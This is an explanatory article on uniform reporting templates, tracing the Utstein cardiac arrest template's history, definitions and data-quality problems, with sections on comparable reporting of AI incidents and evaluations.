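# Uniform reporting templates for AI incidents and evaluations

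## What a uniform reporting template is and what makes reports comparable

A uniform reporting template is an agreed list of items, each with a definition, that many people fill in the same way for one kind of event or study. Specialists in resuscitation began the best-known one, for cardiac arrest, at a meeting in 1990. Trauma doctors, disaster planners, medical researchers and road safety regulators have since written their own templates, and more recently organisations that track failures of artificial intelligence (AI) have too. They all want to be able to compare reports. A hospital or a software company can describe its own cases truthfully, but an outsider still can't tell whether it does better or worse than another if the two counted different cases or used the same word to mean different things.

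Two hypothetical ambulance services each had 20 patients last year who survived a cardiac arrest, in which the heart suddenly stops pumping. Service A divides by all 400 patients its crews tried to resuscitate and reports 5% survival. Service B reports 25% because it divides by 80, counting only arrests that a bystander witnessed and in which the heart first showed a "shockable" rhythm, one that an electric shock can correct. Both calculations are correct, and the two services could even have had identical results. If each attempted 400 resuscitations, 80 of them in witnessed arrests with a shockable rhythm, and every survivor was among those 80, the fivefold gap comes entirely from the denominator, the number of cases each service divides by.

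### Fields and definitions

A template consists of fields, each for one item of information, such as the patient's age or first heart rhythm. Medical papers usually call a field a "data element" or "variable". *Cardiac Arrest and Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Outcome Reports* (Bray, Grasner and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the cardiac arrest template, sorts its fields into five domains: system, dispatch, patient, process and outcome. It also separates core fields, which every report should contain, from supplementary ones, which are useful but optional. For example, whether a bystander gave cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is a core field, while whether the CPR included rescue breaths or only chest compressions is supplementary. The fields are split this way because a poor district cannot collect as much data as a well-funded trial. *Towards a common reporting framework for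 AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, makes a similar allowance by requiring only seven of its 29 criteria.

Each field in a template needs an operational definition, one precise enough that two people would record the same event in the same way. "Response time", for example, could start when the heart stops, when a bystander dials, when the first call centre answers, or when the ambulance agency picks up the transferred call. It could end when the vehicle's wheels stop or when the crew reaches the patient. Bray and colleagues recommend measuring from the first call centre's answer to the moment the wheels stop, and they ask anyone who uses other points to name them. The answer options also have to distinguish between the things a blank can mean, which include "no", "nobody knows" and "nobody wrote it down", so most fields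 in the template offer "unknown" and "not recorded" as separate answers.

AI forms are newer and less well defined. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's template for serious incidents has an "end date" field with no formal definition. One reporter could enter the day the developer fixed the system, and another the day the harm stopped. For a fault that exposed people's medical records, those days might be years apart. In the template they propose, the end date is the date the system returned to normal functioning.

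Denominators need definitions too. Services A and B each gave one survival rate, but the cardiac arrest template calls for two. The first, which Bray and colleagues call system effectiveness, is survival among all attempted resuscitations. The second, system efficacy, is survival in a narrow comparator group that everyone reports, made up of bystander-witnessed arrests with a shockable first rhythm and an attempted resuscitation. If the two invented services are identical, both would report 5% and 25%, and their results would no longer appear to differ.

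In practice it disappears less often than one would hope. Bray and colleagues read 546 research articles that cited the template's 2015 version, and only 6% gave results for the comparator group. Some registries narrowed the group further, to adults or to arrests with a presumed cardiac cause, though Bray and colleagues expect the effect of that narrowing to be small. Even "resuscitation attempted" has more than one meaning. *The UK Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome (OHCAO) project* defines it as chest compressions or attempted defibrillation by ambulance personnel. The 2024 template also counts a confirmed shock before they arrive. A man whom a shopkeeper revives with a public defibrillator is therefore included in the template's denominator but may not be included in the OHCAO project's.

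Even when ambulance services use the same definitions, one city's patients may be older than another's, or more likely to collapse at home alone. According to Bray and colleagues, differences in widely collected core fields, such as age, location, bystander CPR and first heart rhythm, account for about half of the variation between services in survival to hospital discharge or 30 days. Adjusting statistically for these differences is possible only if every service records the fields in the same way.

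### Four measures of data quality

Even when the definitions are settled, the data in a registry (a standing database of cases of one kind) can be poor in four separate ways. *Recommendations for Improving the Quality of Rare Disease Registries* describes a different check for each.

Field completeness is the share of submitted reports that have an entry in a given field. It is easy to measure by counting the blanks.

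Case completeness is the share of events that were reported at all. Measuring it requires a second, independent list of events, because the database doesn't include the ones it missed. *Case completeness in the Norwegian Cardiac Arrest Registry* used the country's patient registry and cause-of-death registry, and found that the cardiac arrest registry held nearly 96% of cases. It also cites a Swedish audit that found 25% of cases missing and a French regional one that found 18% missing. The missing Norwegian patients had survived more often than the registered ones, which matters more than how many were missing. If ten of service A's 400 patients were missing from the registry, five of them survivors, its reported survival rate would be 15 out of 390, or 3.8%, instead of 5%.

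Accuracy against source records means that an entry matches the document it came from. Uleberg, Naberezhneva and colleagues (2023), in *London Trauma Conference December 2022*, compared 49 of the 118 variables in Norway's trauma registry with electronic patient records and reported excellent agreement. Such checks require staff and legal access. *An assessment of the quality of the I-DSD and the I-CAH registries* reports that privacy and ethics rules restricted the comparison to 23 cases for a registry of rare conditions of sex development.

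The source record can itself be wrong. *Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of “Real-Time” Electronic Health Record Documentation* compares two accounts of the same 52 cardiac arrests in a hospital, one from an observer at the scene and one from the health record. The observer's account shows that 90% of patients received adrenaline within five minutes, while the health record shows 81%. A registry that copied the health record perfectly would be rated fully accurate but would still reproduce the discrepancy.

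Inter-rater agreement is how often independent reporters of one event record the same values. *Reliability of the Cerebral Performance Category to classify neurological status among survivors* had three people use full hospital records to grade the brain function of the same 131 cardiac arrest survivors on a standard scale. The first reader put 92% of patients in the favourable categories, the second 89% and the third 74%. If the three had worked in different cities, those cities would have seemed to differ in quality of care.

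Raw percentages can flatter here, because two people who both write "no" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register*, two raters agreed for 91.9% of 111 patients on whether the patient had had an earlier transient ischaemic attack (a mini-stroke), yet kappa was only 0.54. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 82%. The researchers thought kappa was artificially low because the answers were so unevenly split between yes and no. A second statistic, less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.91.

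A template affects field completeness most directly, because its designers can make a field compulsory and software can reject a form with a blank in it. Neither step brings in unfiled reports, corrects wrong entries, or makes two people reading the same patient chart agree. A compulsory field may even lower accuracy if a tired paramedic who did not see the heart monitor picks an answer to get past the screen. *Performance evaluation of a multinational data platform for critical care in Asia* describes seven registries that had 98.9% of their core data in place and a detailed dictionary of definitions, but nobody had tested whether two staff members would code the same patient alike. They may well have done so, but the 98.9% is not evidence either way.

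### How a group agrees on a template

No experiment can settle the choice of most fields in a template, so developers use formal methods for reaching consensus, chiefly the Delphi process and the nominal group technique. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) explains both.

In the Delphi process, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts do not meet. Organisers send each panel member a questionnaire listing candidate fields, and the member rates each one, often from 1 to 9, and adds comments. The organisers then send the same list back with the member's own earlier rating, the panel's median, and a selection of anonymous comments. The member rates everything again and may change or keep each score. Two rounds are usual, because people drop out of longer exercises. Before they start, the organisers must decide what counts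 as agreement. One rule for a nine-point scale accepts an item with a median of 7 or more and rejects one with a median of 3 or less, unless a third of the panel rates it at the opposite end of the scale, in which case there is no consensus. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) defines the method by its anonymity, repeated rounds and controlled feedback. A "modified" Delphi changes some part of it, for example by adding a meeting.

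The nominal group technique brings a small group together in a room. McMillan and colleagues report a recommended maximum of seven people, Logullo and colleagues one of nine. Participants first write down ideas in silence for up to 20 minutes. They then take turns reading out one idea each, without discussion, until nobody has a new one. Next, the group discusses the list so that everyone understands each item, and merges items that overlap. Finally, each person privately ranks a few favourites, commonly five, with five points for the best, and the facilitator adds up the scores. The process can fit into an afternoon, which suits a search for ideas. A Delphi panel takes weeks or months but can include far more people, which lends authority to a guideline. It also shields junior members from the influence of senior ones.

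Both methods measure what experts will accept, which may differ from what reporters will fill in. The 2024 cardiac arrest revision used a modified Delphi with 16 participants and an 85% agreement threshold. If an item failed to reach the threshold in two surveys, the 2015 version stayed unchanged. This keeps new data comparable with older data, but it can also preserve rarely used fields. None of the 546 articles reported the field for a ventricular assist device, a mechanical heart pump. The group discussed dropping such fields, could not agree, and kept this one.

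### Incidents, near misses, hazards and flaws

Failures of AI systems are harder to count than cardiac arrests because they have no natural unit, such as one patient whose heart has stopped. The terms for these failures also overlap.

A hospital program that suggests drug doses might confuse milligrams with micrograms for one drug. This error is a flaw, meaning any behaviour or condition of an AI system that breaks a safety or security expectation, whether or not harm has followed. It is also a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. If a pharmacist spots a thousandfold overdose before it reaches the ward, that is a near miss. If a patient takes the dose and falls ill, it is an incident. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting system, makes flaw the broadest of these categories and adds that security professionals tend to say "vulnerability" where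 safety engineers say "hazard".

Organisations disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as hazards. The public AI Incident Database counts "near harm" as an incident. The pharmacist's catch would therefore be a hazard in one collection and an incident in the other, and the two could receive identical reports all year and publish different totals. Laws in Europe, California and New York define incidents more narrowly still. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats near-miss reporting as one of several design choices that may suit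 some reporting systems better than others. That seems right, but when systems choose differently, their totals can't be compared, just as when services A and B choose their own denominators.

Deciding what counts as a single incident is a harder problem. If the dosing program makes the same error in 30 hospitals, that could be counted as one incident or 30. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open questions. Without an answer, even the numerator of an incident rate depends on the judgment of whoever is counting.

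### Unplanned events and designed tests

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers choose tasks, run the model on them and score the results. Developers publish many of these results in a model report, also called a model card or system card, which accompanies the model's release. Evaluations test for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that incidents can come from things those tests did not anticipate, such as unexpected uses, attacks or behaviour that emerges only after release.

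Two accurate evaluations of the same model can produce different scores if the testers use different scoring rules or different elicitation (the prompts, tools and settings used to draw out a model's best performance). For example, suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving each task on any attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 10%. A tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds will report about 65%.

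Evaluation reports also need defined fields to be comparable, but most of these fields differ from those in incident reports, because testers design the evaluations they report, while incident reporters describe events they did not design.

| Matter | Incident report | Evaluation report |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, version, product through which people used it | Model, version, tools and settings |
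| Course of events | Start, detection and end, each possibly uncertain | Procedure, fixed in advance |
| Denominator | Number of uses, which the reporter seldom knows | Number of tasks and attempts, which the tester chose |
| Outcome | Who or what came to harm, and how badly | Score, and the rule for scoring |
| Explanation | Suspected causes, open to revision | Elicitation, and known limits of the test |

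The fields of an evaluation report should let another team repeat the test. Incidents are not something to repeat, so the fields of an incident report have to help readers reconstruct what happened from partial knowledge. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and links an initial report to follow-up and final reports as facts emerge. An evaluation report has little use for either feature, because testers should be able to look up details such as how many attempts the model had.

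Both kinds of report need the system field in the same form so that a reader can compare an incident with the tests that the same model passed. The field requires more detail than it first appears to. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it and the user's location, because one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products at once. Most of the reporting systems that the team surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

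## How the cardiac arrest template was negotiated

Researchers in Seattle proposed a common report for cardiac arrest ten years before anyone agreed on one. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Eisenberg, Bergner and Hearne, 1980) reviewed journal articles from the 1970s on paramedic programmes that had attempted at least 25 resuscitations. It found 21 articles, from 15 places in the United States, which used four different definitions of a case. The share of patients who left hospital alive ranged from 3.5% to 31%. Few of the studies had a control group, so readers had to rely mostly on the raw rates.

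They proposed a short form on which a service would report whether the patient had underlying heart disease, whether anyone witnessed the arrest, whether the heart was in ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia (the shockable rhythms), and whether the patient reached a hospital ward and left it alive. Where possible, the service would also break the results down by the time from collapse to CPR and to definitive care. Most of these fields are still in the template, but in 1980 they were one team's suggestion, and a decade later researchers were still defining their cases in different ways.

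### Survival in 29 cities

Eisenberg, Horwood and colleagues (1990), in *Cardiac Arrest and Resuscitation*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, covering 39 ambulance programmes in 29 communities across eight countries and using studies with at least 100 cases each. Survival to discharge ranged from 2% to 25% for all heart rhythms (though one entry in their table is 26%) and from 3% to 33% for ventricular fibrillation alone.

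The programmes had counted very different patients. Fourteen included only arrests with a cardiac cause, eight included every cause, three included only arrests from ischaemic heart disease, and six left out injuries. The other eight gave no definition. Thirteen programmes let crews withhold treatment when resuscitation looked impossible, without saying how crews should decide that. Even the definition of "ventricular fibrillation" varied. Four programmes included ventricular tachycardia, while one counted only the coarse form, in which the heart's electrical activity is still strong.

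Eisenberg and colleagues found that average survival was 5% where basic ambulance technicians worked alone and without defibrillators. It was 16% or 17% where technicians arrived first and paramedics followed, presumably because CPR began sooner. They conceded that differences in method and terminology could conceivably explain the whole gap, but thought the steady rise from simpler to more sophisticated services suggested a real effect. That is reasonable, since inconsistent definitions would have to line up with the type of service to produce such a trend. An effect of service type would not explain the spread within each type, however. Among the basic services, survival from ventricular fibrillation ranged from 3% to 20%, and a city official with a poor figure could not have known whether to buy defibrillators or change how survival was calculated.

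The paper called the terminology a "Babel" and asked for common definitions and a common format. Later that year, *Survival rates from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Eisenberg, Cummins and colleagues, 1990) reviewed 74 studies from 36 communities and found five definitions of a case and 11 of a survivor, with survival rates from 2% to 44%. If every combination were possible, a service could choose among 55 survival rates for the same year's patients. The review recommended using the rate of survival to hospital discharge among adults with a witnessed arrest of presumed cardiac cause whose first identified rhythm was ventricular fibrillation.

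### Two meetings in 1990

The negotiations had already begun when that recommendation appeared in November 1990. In June, the European and Australian resuscitation councils, the American Heart Association and Canada's Heart and Stroke Foundation sent representatives to Utstein Abbey, on an island near Stavanger in Norway. The Laerdal Foundation, which supports work in acute medicine, hosted the meeting. *ILCOR past and present* (2005), an editorial by founding members of the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), calls this the first important joint venture of the world's resuscitation councils. *The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation*, a review of the committee's first 25 years, also includes the Resuscitation Council of Southern Africa among the guests, but the guidelines that followed name only the other four bodies.

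Participants at the first meeting discussed resuscitation terms and the lack of a standard language for reporting cardiac arrests outside hospital. This focus on vocabulary probably made agreement easier, because no council had to change how its members treated patients. At a second meeting, in Surrey, England, in December 1990, participants adopted what they named the "Utstein style".

*Recommended guidelines for uniform reporting of data from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Cummins, Chamberlain, Abramson and colleagues, 1991) set out the result on behalf of the four organisations. Richard Cummins had also worked on both of the 1990 surveys from Seattle. The guidelines begin by explaining why nobody had produced a uniform format before. Many specialties and organisations were involved in resuscitation, and each had a legitimate claim to the subject. A format from any one of them would have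 looked like that group's own.

Joint publication addressed this problem. According to Idris, Becker and colleagues (1996), in *Utstein-Style Guidelines for Uniform Reporting of Laboratory CPR Research*, the recommendations came out simultaneously in two American journals, the European council's journal, and major French and German ones. A cardiologist in Lyon and an emergency doctor in Ohio could each find the same definitions in a journal they already read.

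The four organisations and their South African counterpart then founded ILCOR, which first met in November 1992 and later took over the template. *ILCOR past and present* quotes a delegate who said in 1995 that the committee had never needed to vote in seven meetings. ILCOR's later revisions of the template involved votes.

### From the population to the survivors

The template starts with everyone who lives in a service's area and narrows the count in steps. Perkins, Jacobs and colleagues (2014) describe the steps most clearly, in the version that most later papers call the 2015 template. The table applies these steps to service A from the previous section, with additional invented numbers.

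| Step | Who remains in the count | Service A |
|---|---|---|
| Population served | Everyone in the service's area | 600,000 |
| Arrests attended | Patients without signs of circulation | 700 |
| Resuscitation attempted | Patients to whom crews gave chest compressions or an attempted shock | 400 |
| Bystander-witnessed | Patients whose arrest someone outside the organised response saw or heard | 170 |
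| Shockable first rhythm | Patients whom a defibrillator could help when someone first attached it | 80 |
| Survived | Patients alive at hospital discharge or after 30 days | 20 |

At each step the service also accounts for the people who drop out of the count. For the 300 patients whom service A's crews did not try to resuscitate, it reports how many had a written instruction against resuscitation, were obviously dead or turned out to have signs of life. It reports arrests that the crew witnessed separately, since response time means little when the ambulance is already there. An off-duty paramedic who sees a stranger collapse counts as a bystander, because the definition depends on whether the emergency system sent the person.

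Outcomes have four levels, and a service needs all of them because it may restart many hearts while few of those patients survive to leave hospital. The lowest level is return of spontaneous circulation, meaning that the patient's own heart produces a pulse or blood pressure again, however briefly. The second, "survived event", means that circulation lasts until hospital staff take over. The third is survival to discharge or to 30 days, whichever a health system finds easier to collect, and the fourth is survival with good brain function.

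### Why there are two survival rates

The comparator, the group of 80 used to calculate service A's 25%, came from a search for cases that are alike everywhere. It is limited to cases where a bystander saw the collapse, so the patient had not been lying undiscovered for an hour, and where the first rhythm was shockable. A defibrillator can help these patients, so their outcome depends a good deal on how fast the service brings one.

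Comparing only the narrow group also makes the results less affected by crews' decisions about whom to treat. Eisenberg and colleagues noted in the 29-city study that no clear line separates a patient who is dead on arrival from one whom a crew might still revive. If service A's crews stopped attempting 100 hopeless resuscitations a year, its overall survival rate would rise from 5% to 6.7% with the same number of survivors. Its 25% survival rate in the narrow group would barely change, because few crews would give up on a patient who has just collapsed in front of witnesses with a shockable rhythm.

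The comparator was originally even narrower. The 1991 guidelines concentrated on arrests that were presumed to have a cardiac cause, were in ventricular fibrillation, and had not been witnessed by the ambulance crew. But Perkins and colleagues report that some communities classed only several percent of their arrests as non-cardiac, and others up to 40%. If service A removed 4% of its 400 patients as non-cardiac, and none of them had survived, its survival rate would be 5.2%. If it removed 40%, again with no survivors among them, the rate would be 8.3%. The rule was meant to make cases equivalent but had made results harder to compare, and the 2014 revision removed cause from the comparator.

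Reporting all treated arrests beside the comparator guards against the opposite mistake of judging a service on a favourable minority of its patients. That minority has been shrinking because ventricular fibrillation has become less common as a first rhythm. A slow service can also shrink it, because without prompt CPR and a shock, ventricular fibrillation tends to decay into asystole, a flat line that no shock can correct. A patient whom a faster crew would have found in a shockable rhythm then still counts among the 400 but never enters the slower service's comparator group, so that service's 25% may overstate its performance.

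Another drawback is the small number of patients. With only 80, chance alone could move a 25% survival rate by nine points either way in a given year.

The 2014 statement itself describes the comparator inconsistently. Most passages define it as bystander-witnessed arrests with a shockable rhythm, but one also requires bystander CPR, which would exclude patients whose witnesses only called for help. Bray and colleagues noticed another inconsistency, that the flowchart required an attempted resuscitation and the text did not. They later found that registries disagreed on this point. The 2024 version has new flowcharts for both rates.

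### The 2004 simplification

In April 2002 an ILCOR task force met in Melbourne to review a decade's experience. Jacobs, Nadkarni and colleagues (2004) published the outcome as the first edition under the title *Cardiac Arrest and Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Outcome Reports*. Their rule, which has shaped the template since, was to change a field or its definition only on the basis of published data and the experience of registries that had used it. This prevented committees' changing preferences from making new data hard to compare with old.

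Within this limit, the task force widened the template's focus from arrests presumed to have a cardiac cause to all arrests that ambulance services treated, whatever the first rhythm and whether or not anyone had witnessed them. It changed the test for cardiac arrest from the absence of a pulse in the neck to the absence of signs of circulation, and it began to count bystanders' attempts at defibrillation. It also tried to reduce complexity by using one form for arrests inside and outside hospital, in both adults and children.

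After what Perkins and colleagues describe as repeated attempts to make the combined form work, their group split it again because hospital patients have different illnesses and receive different care. The group also judged that users would accept two forms more readily than one, although a single form had looked simpler. The two forms kept the same definitions unless there was a strong reason for them to differ.

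### Weighing importance against difficulty, 2012 to 2014

The next revision started from evidence that services were not collecting the data listed as essential in the template. A comparison of 13 registries in 13 countries had found that they collected about two thirds of the 2004 core fields and 43% of the recommended times. Researchers had also linked survival to factors the core fields did not cover, such as CPR instructions given by telephone and hospital care after the heart restarts.

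The collaborators met in Vienna in October 2012 and in Melbourne in April 2013, where small groups sorted the candidate fields. A field was to be core if evidence showed it mattered, though this criterion was "tempered by the practical challenges" of collecting and checking the field. The wider group then rated each classification on a five-point scale. Any field with less than 85% agreement went to a second round along with newly suggested fields, and after that round every field had passed.

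Earlier versions recommended a long list of timings, but after applying this test the revisers kept only two as core: response time and time to the first shock. Nobody can know when an unwitnessed arrest began. Few services routinely recorded when the crew reached the patient's side, and a paramedic busy with a dying patient is unlikely to note accurately when compressions began or when the pulse returned. Also, if the dispatcher's clock runs two minutes ahead of the defibrillator's, an interval measured from one to the other is wrong by two minutes, however careful everyone was. The group therefore repeated its predecessors' advice to use one clock.

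In other cases, the group prioritised importance. It made core fields of whether the dispatcher recognised the arrest and gave CPR instructions, and of attempts to reopen blocked heart arteries in hospital. Survival at 12 months stayed supplementary because following patients for a year is hard. "Any return of circulation" stayed core so that new data would be comparable with old. The finished list had 23 core fields, ordered to follow the patient from the street to the hospital, because the group now wanted both researchers and people who run ambulance services to use the form.

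Cause of arrest was among the most contentious subjects. Under the 2004 rule, reporters presumed a cardiac cause unless another was obvious. *The role of contributing factors, triggers, and prodromal symptoms*, a later review, reports that this rule may have misclassified deaths as cardiac in as many as 40% of cases, judging by death certificates. The 2014 group replaced "presumed cardiac" with a "medical" category, alongside separate categories for trauma, drug overdose, drowning, electrocution and asphyxia. The medical category is easier to apply consistently, but it groups heart attacks, severe asthma attacks and internal bleeding together, and the review cites studies in which outcomes for individual causes differed from those for the combined category.

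### The 2024 update

Bray and colleagues began with the survey of published articles described in the previous section. Only 3.6% of the articles reported whether the dispatcher recognised the arrest, and 8% reported whether the dispatcher gave CPR instructions. The group's predecessors had just added both as core fields. Collecting either may mean getting recordings from another agency and listening to them. The group still kept both as core because they are important to survival.

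The choice of core times does not seem to follow a consistent rule. The 2014 group removed the crew's arrival at the patient's side because few services recorded it. The 2024 version restores it, in a core list of eight recommended times that runs from the first answered call to arrival at hospital. One argument for the longer list is that a registry that stores each time can calculate whichever interval another registry uses. But it also requires more recording from services that had struggled with the old list.

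Over three rounds of surveys, the 16 participants, who were nurses, paramedics and physicians, redefined or modified 25 items, added 14 and dropped five. Thirteen of the 14 additions were supplementary, which suggests that a group like this settles disagreements by making an item optional, since that satisfies the person who wants it and puts little burden on the others. The new items include whether an app or text message alerted a volunteer to the arrest, whether the volunteer accepted, and who gave the first CPR and the first shock. Temperature control after resuscitation, which was core in 2014, became supplementary, and transport to hospital went from supplementary to core.

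The group kept "medical" as a category of cause, citing studies of hospital and autopsy records in which only 30% to 60% of non-traumatic arrests had an underlying cardiac cause. Registries that want more detail can now use optional subgroups, such as respiratory causes and terminal illness. The group also wrote a separate minimal dataset for regions where emergency services are still developing and an ambulance may never reach the patient.

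### How far the method spread

*Utstein Style for emergency care* (2021), a review of the format's first 30 years, searched the literature for publications from Utstein-style meetings or from groups that had used the format. It found 30 publications, from many countries and several medical disciplines. Some had appeared in more than one journal, as the original had. The subjects include drowning, newborn babies, cardiac arrests in hospital and the teaching of resuscitation. Planners of disaster medicine also used the approach.

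The 1996 laboratory template shows how the method spread to animal research. High doses of adrenaline improved survival in most animal models of cardiac arrest but not in people, and Idris and colleagues suspected that some such conflicts came from differences in how laboratories designed and described their experiments. An earlier review by Idris had found that animal studies had no uniform definition even of "return of spontaneous circulation". Researchers from 25 countries and eight organisations worked on the problem at three conferences in 1994, then published the agreed terms simultaneously in an American and a European journal.

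Thirty publications show that specialists liked the method, but not that services used the forms. Adoption could be slow even where interest was strong. *Task-shift Model in Pre-hospital Care and Standardized Nationwide Data Collection in Japan* reports that the Utstein style reached Japan in the early 1990s and its fire agency began registering every out-of-hospital arrest in July 1994. But the registry did not follow the template, and it lacked the first heart rhythm, the cause and the patient's brain function. An official commission recommended the Utstein fields in 2003, and the registry began using them in 2005, 14 years after the guidelines appeared.

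## What the cardiac arrest and trauma templates did for data quality

Trauma care has provided the most direct test of whether hospitals can fill in such a template. Members of the German, Italian, Scandinavian and British trauma registries agreed on an Utstein template for severe injuries, with 36 core fields. They did so because existing registries defined even common items differently, which had led an earlier European group to give up on comparing their outcomes. Ringdal, Lossius and colleagues (2011), in *Collecting core data in severely injured patients using a consensus trauma template*, then invited 42 trauma centres to each try the template on up to 50 consecutive badly injured patients admitted between September and November 2009. Ten centres never replied, four declined for lack of resources, and four agreed but sent nothing. The remaining 24, in 14 countries, supplied usable data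 on 783 patients.

### Field completeness

The target was for each field to be at least 80% complete. Of the 36 fields, 20 were more than 90% complete, another eight were above 80%, and the remaining eight were below the target. The least complete field was the time until a patient's blood acidity returned to normal, which was recorded for only 48% of patients. Seven centres did not collect it. Breathing rate before arrival at hospital was also among the least complete fields, and eight centres said it was difficult to collect.

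These are good figures, but the study's design favoured them. Nine of the 24 centres had helped to develop the template, and the centres least able to fill it in were presumably among the 18 that dropped out. The percentages also appear to cover only the centres that collected a given field, and only 13 of the 36 fields were collected by every centre. One of the three fields with a perfect score, the code for each injury on a standard severity scale, was certain to get one because the researchers had excluded the 12 patients whose codes were missing.

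The template reduced the number of blanks by letting crews choose a range when they had no exact figure for blood pressure or breathing rate. A paramedic can estimate the range by feeling for pulses and examining the chest. Accepting ranges raised completeness for breathing rate by 23.2% before hospital and 17.6% in hospital, and for blood pressure by 8.9% and 1.9%. Ranges are less precise and weaken later statistical analysis, but Ringdal and colleagues considered them plainly better than no data.

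In the survival field, inconsistent definitions were a more serious problem than missing data. The field held a usable answer for 93% of patients, but 11 of the 24 centres did not use the template's definition, which is whether the patient was alive 30 days after the injury. Six recorded the outcome at the end of acute care, three recorded it at 30 days but only for patients still in hospital, and two recorded it at the end of the stay, including rehabilitation. The first six centres would therefore record a patient who left acute care after two weeks and died in a rehabilitation unit on day 20 as a survivor, although the template counts her as a death.

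Cardiac arrest registries also have some well-filled fields and some neglected ones. *Emergency medical services, treatment of cardiac arrest patients and cardiac arrest registries* (Strömsöe, Tjelmeland and Masterson, 2025) surveyed 27 European countries and found that 22 had a registry of arrests outside hospital, nine of them covering the whole population. Most registries had ambulance service information for most of their cases, but much less information from hospitals, especially on patients' brain function and later quality of life. An ambulance service can require its own crews to fill in a form, but has to ask another organisation what happened to the patient afterwards.

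Coverage has grown since Tjelmeland, Masterson and colleagues (2020) reported on a similar survey of 28 countries in *Description of Emergency Medical Services, treatment of cardiac arrest patients*. Twenty of those countries had registries then, and six of the 20 covered everyone. Thirteen registries recorded brain function at discharge, and only seven countries collected any information on quality of life, in some areas. Both surveys relied on what national contacts said about their registries, and neither measured how much data was missing.

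The 2025 survey also found that countries still start and stop the response-time clock at different points, even though the cardiac arrest template defines both. The choice of starting point alone can change the result by several minutes. Ten countries reported a median urban response time of under ten minutes, but some of those medians might have been ten minutes or more if measured between another country's start and stop points.

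### Finding the cases

The Norwegian registry's 96% case completeness took a lot of work to establish. For 2015 to 2017, the registry held 8,612 arrests outside hospital. *Case completeness in the Norwegian Cardiac Arrest Registry* searched the national patient and cause-of-death registries for diagnoses and procedures that suggested a cardiac arrest, and found 11,114 possible patients, of whom 3,469 were already in the cardiac arrest registry. Someone then had to check the records of the other 7,645, and a representative of the registry travelled to all 18 health trusts to help. Only 344 turned out to be arrests that the registry should have included.

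Of the missing patients whom someone had tried to resuscitate, 38% were alive after 30 days, compared with 15% of those already registered. There were so few of them that adding them left the overall survival rate at about 15%. But the 97 survivors among them raised the number of known survivors by 9%, from 7.3 to 7.9 a year per 100,000 inhabitants. A health ministry using the uncorrected count would have planned too few rehabilitation places.

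The survival advantage may come partly from how the researchers searched. They found two thirds of the missing patients in the hospital data, which mostly covers people who lived long enough to be admitted. Someone who dies at home may have a death certificate that lists heart disease, and a search for "cardiac arrest" would miss them. The researchers acknowledge that reading every ambulance form might have uncovered more cases. The Swedish auditors who found 25% of cases missing did read ambulance forms, for a third of the country's population, so the method of checking could explain some of the difference between the two countries' results.

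Services can also introduce bias through how they find cases. *The UK Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome (OHCAO) project* reports that early work in Britain identified five ways ambulance services found their cardiac arrests. English services were reporting survival to discharge of 2% to 12%, a wider spread than chance would produce. The project's protocol explains that relying only on the codes call handlers enter can bias the results. When a handler recognises a cardiac arrest, the caller gets CPR instructions and the ambulance comes faster, so these patients survive more often than those whose arrest the handler missed.

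If handlers at the invented service A recognised 280 of its 400 arrests, including those of 18 of the 20 survivors, a registry built from call codes would show a survival rate of 6.4% (18 of 280) instead of 5%. This could happen even if all 280 reports were complete and accurate and the service correctly applied the template's definition of a case to each patient it looked at.

### Sweden and Ireland

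Sweden and Ireland should have been an easy case for using common data to explain why survival differs between countries. Ireland modelled its registry on Sweden's, and both registries search for missed cases and check entries against original records. *Apples to apples* (Masterson, Strömsöe and colleagues, 2018) compared all patients whom ambulance crews in the two countries had tried to resuscitate from 2012 to 2014. The managers of the two registries first met to decide which fields were comparable, and the researchers dropped any field more than 25% blank in either country.

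| | Ireland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,886 | 15,303 |
| Survival, all patients | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Survival, comparator group | 22.2% | 31.7% |
| Survival, arrests that the crew witnessed | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of arrests that the crew witnessed | 5.9% | 15.2% |
| Median age | 66 | 71 |
| Median response time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |

Part of the overall gap arose because Sweden had proportionally more than twice as many patients whose hearts stopped in front of an ambulance crew, and who therefore got immediate treatment. Without them, the survival rates would be about 9.5% in Sweden and 5.3% in Ireland, which is still a large difference. Ireland's patients were younger, which should have raised its survival rate. Sweden also counted survivors as people alive after 30 days, while Ireland counted people who had left hospital alive. Masterson and colleagues thought this mattered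 little, because the two figures are almost the same in studies that report both.

The comparator group, which here included only adults whose arrests had a presumed medical cause, contained 920 Irish and 2,015 Swedish patients. Comparing only this group should have removed most of the remaining differences between patients. Almost the same share of patients in each country, 80%, had received CPR before the ambulance came. But the fire service had started CPR in 16% of those cases in Sweden and 2% in Ireland, while Ireland relied much more on trained volunteers and off-duty professionals. A yes-or-no field for early CPR can't show whether it mattered who started it.

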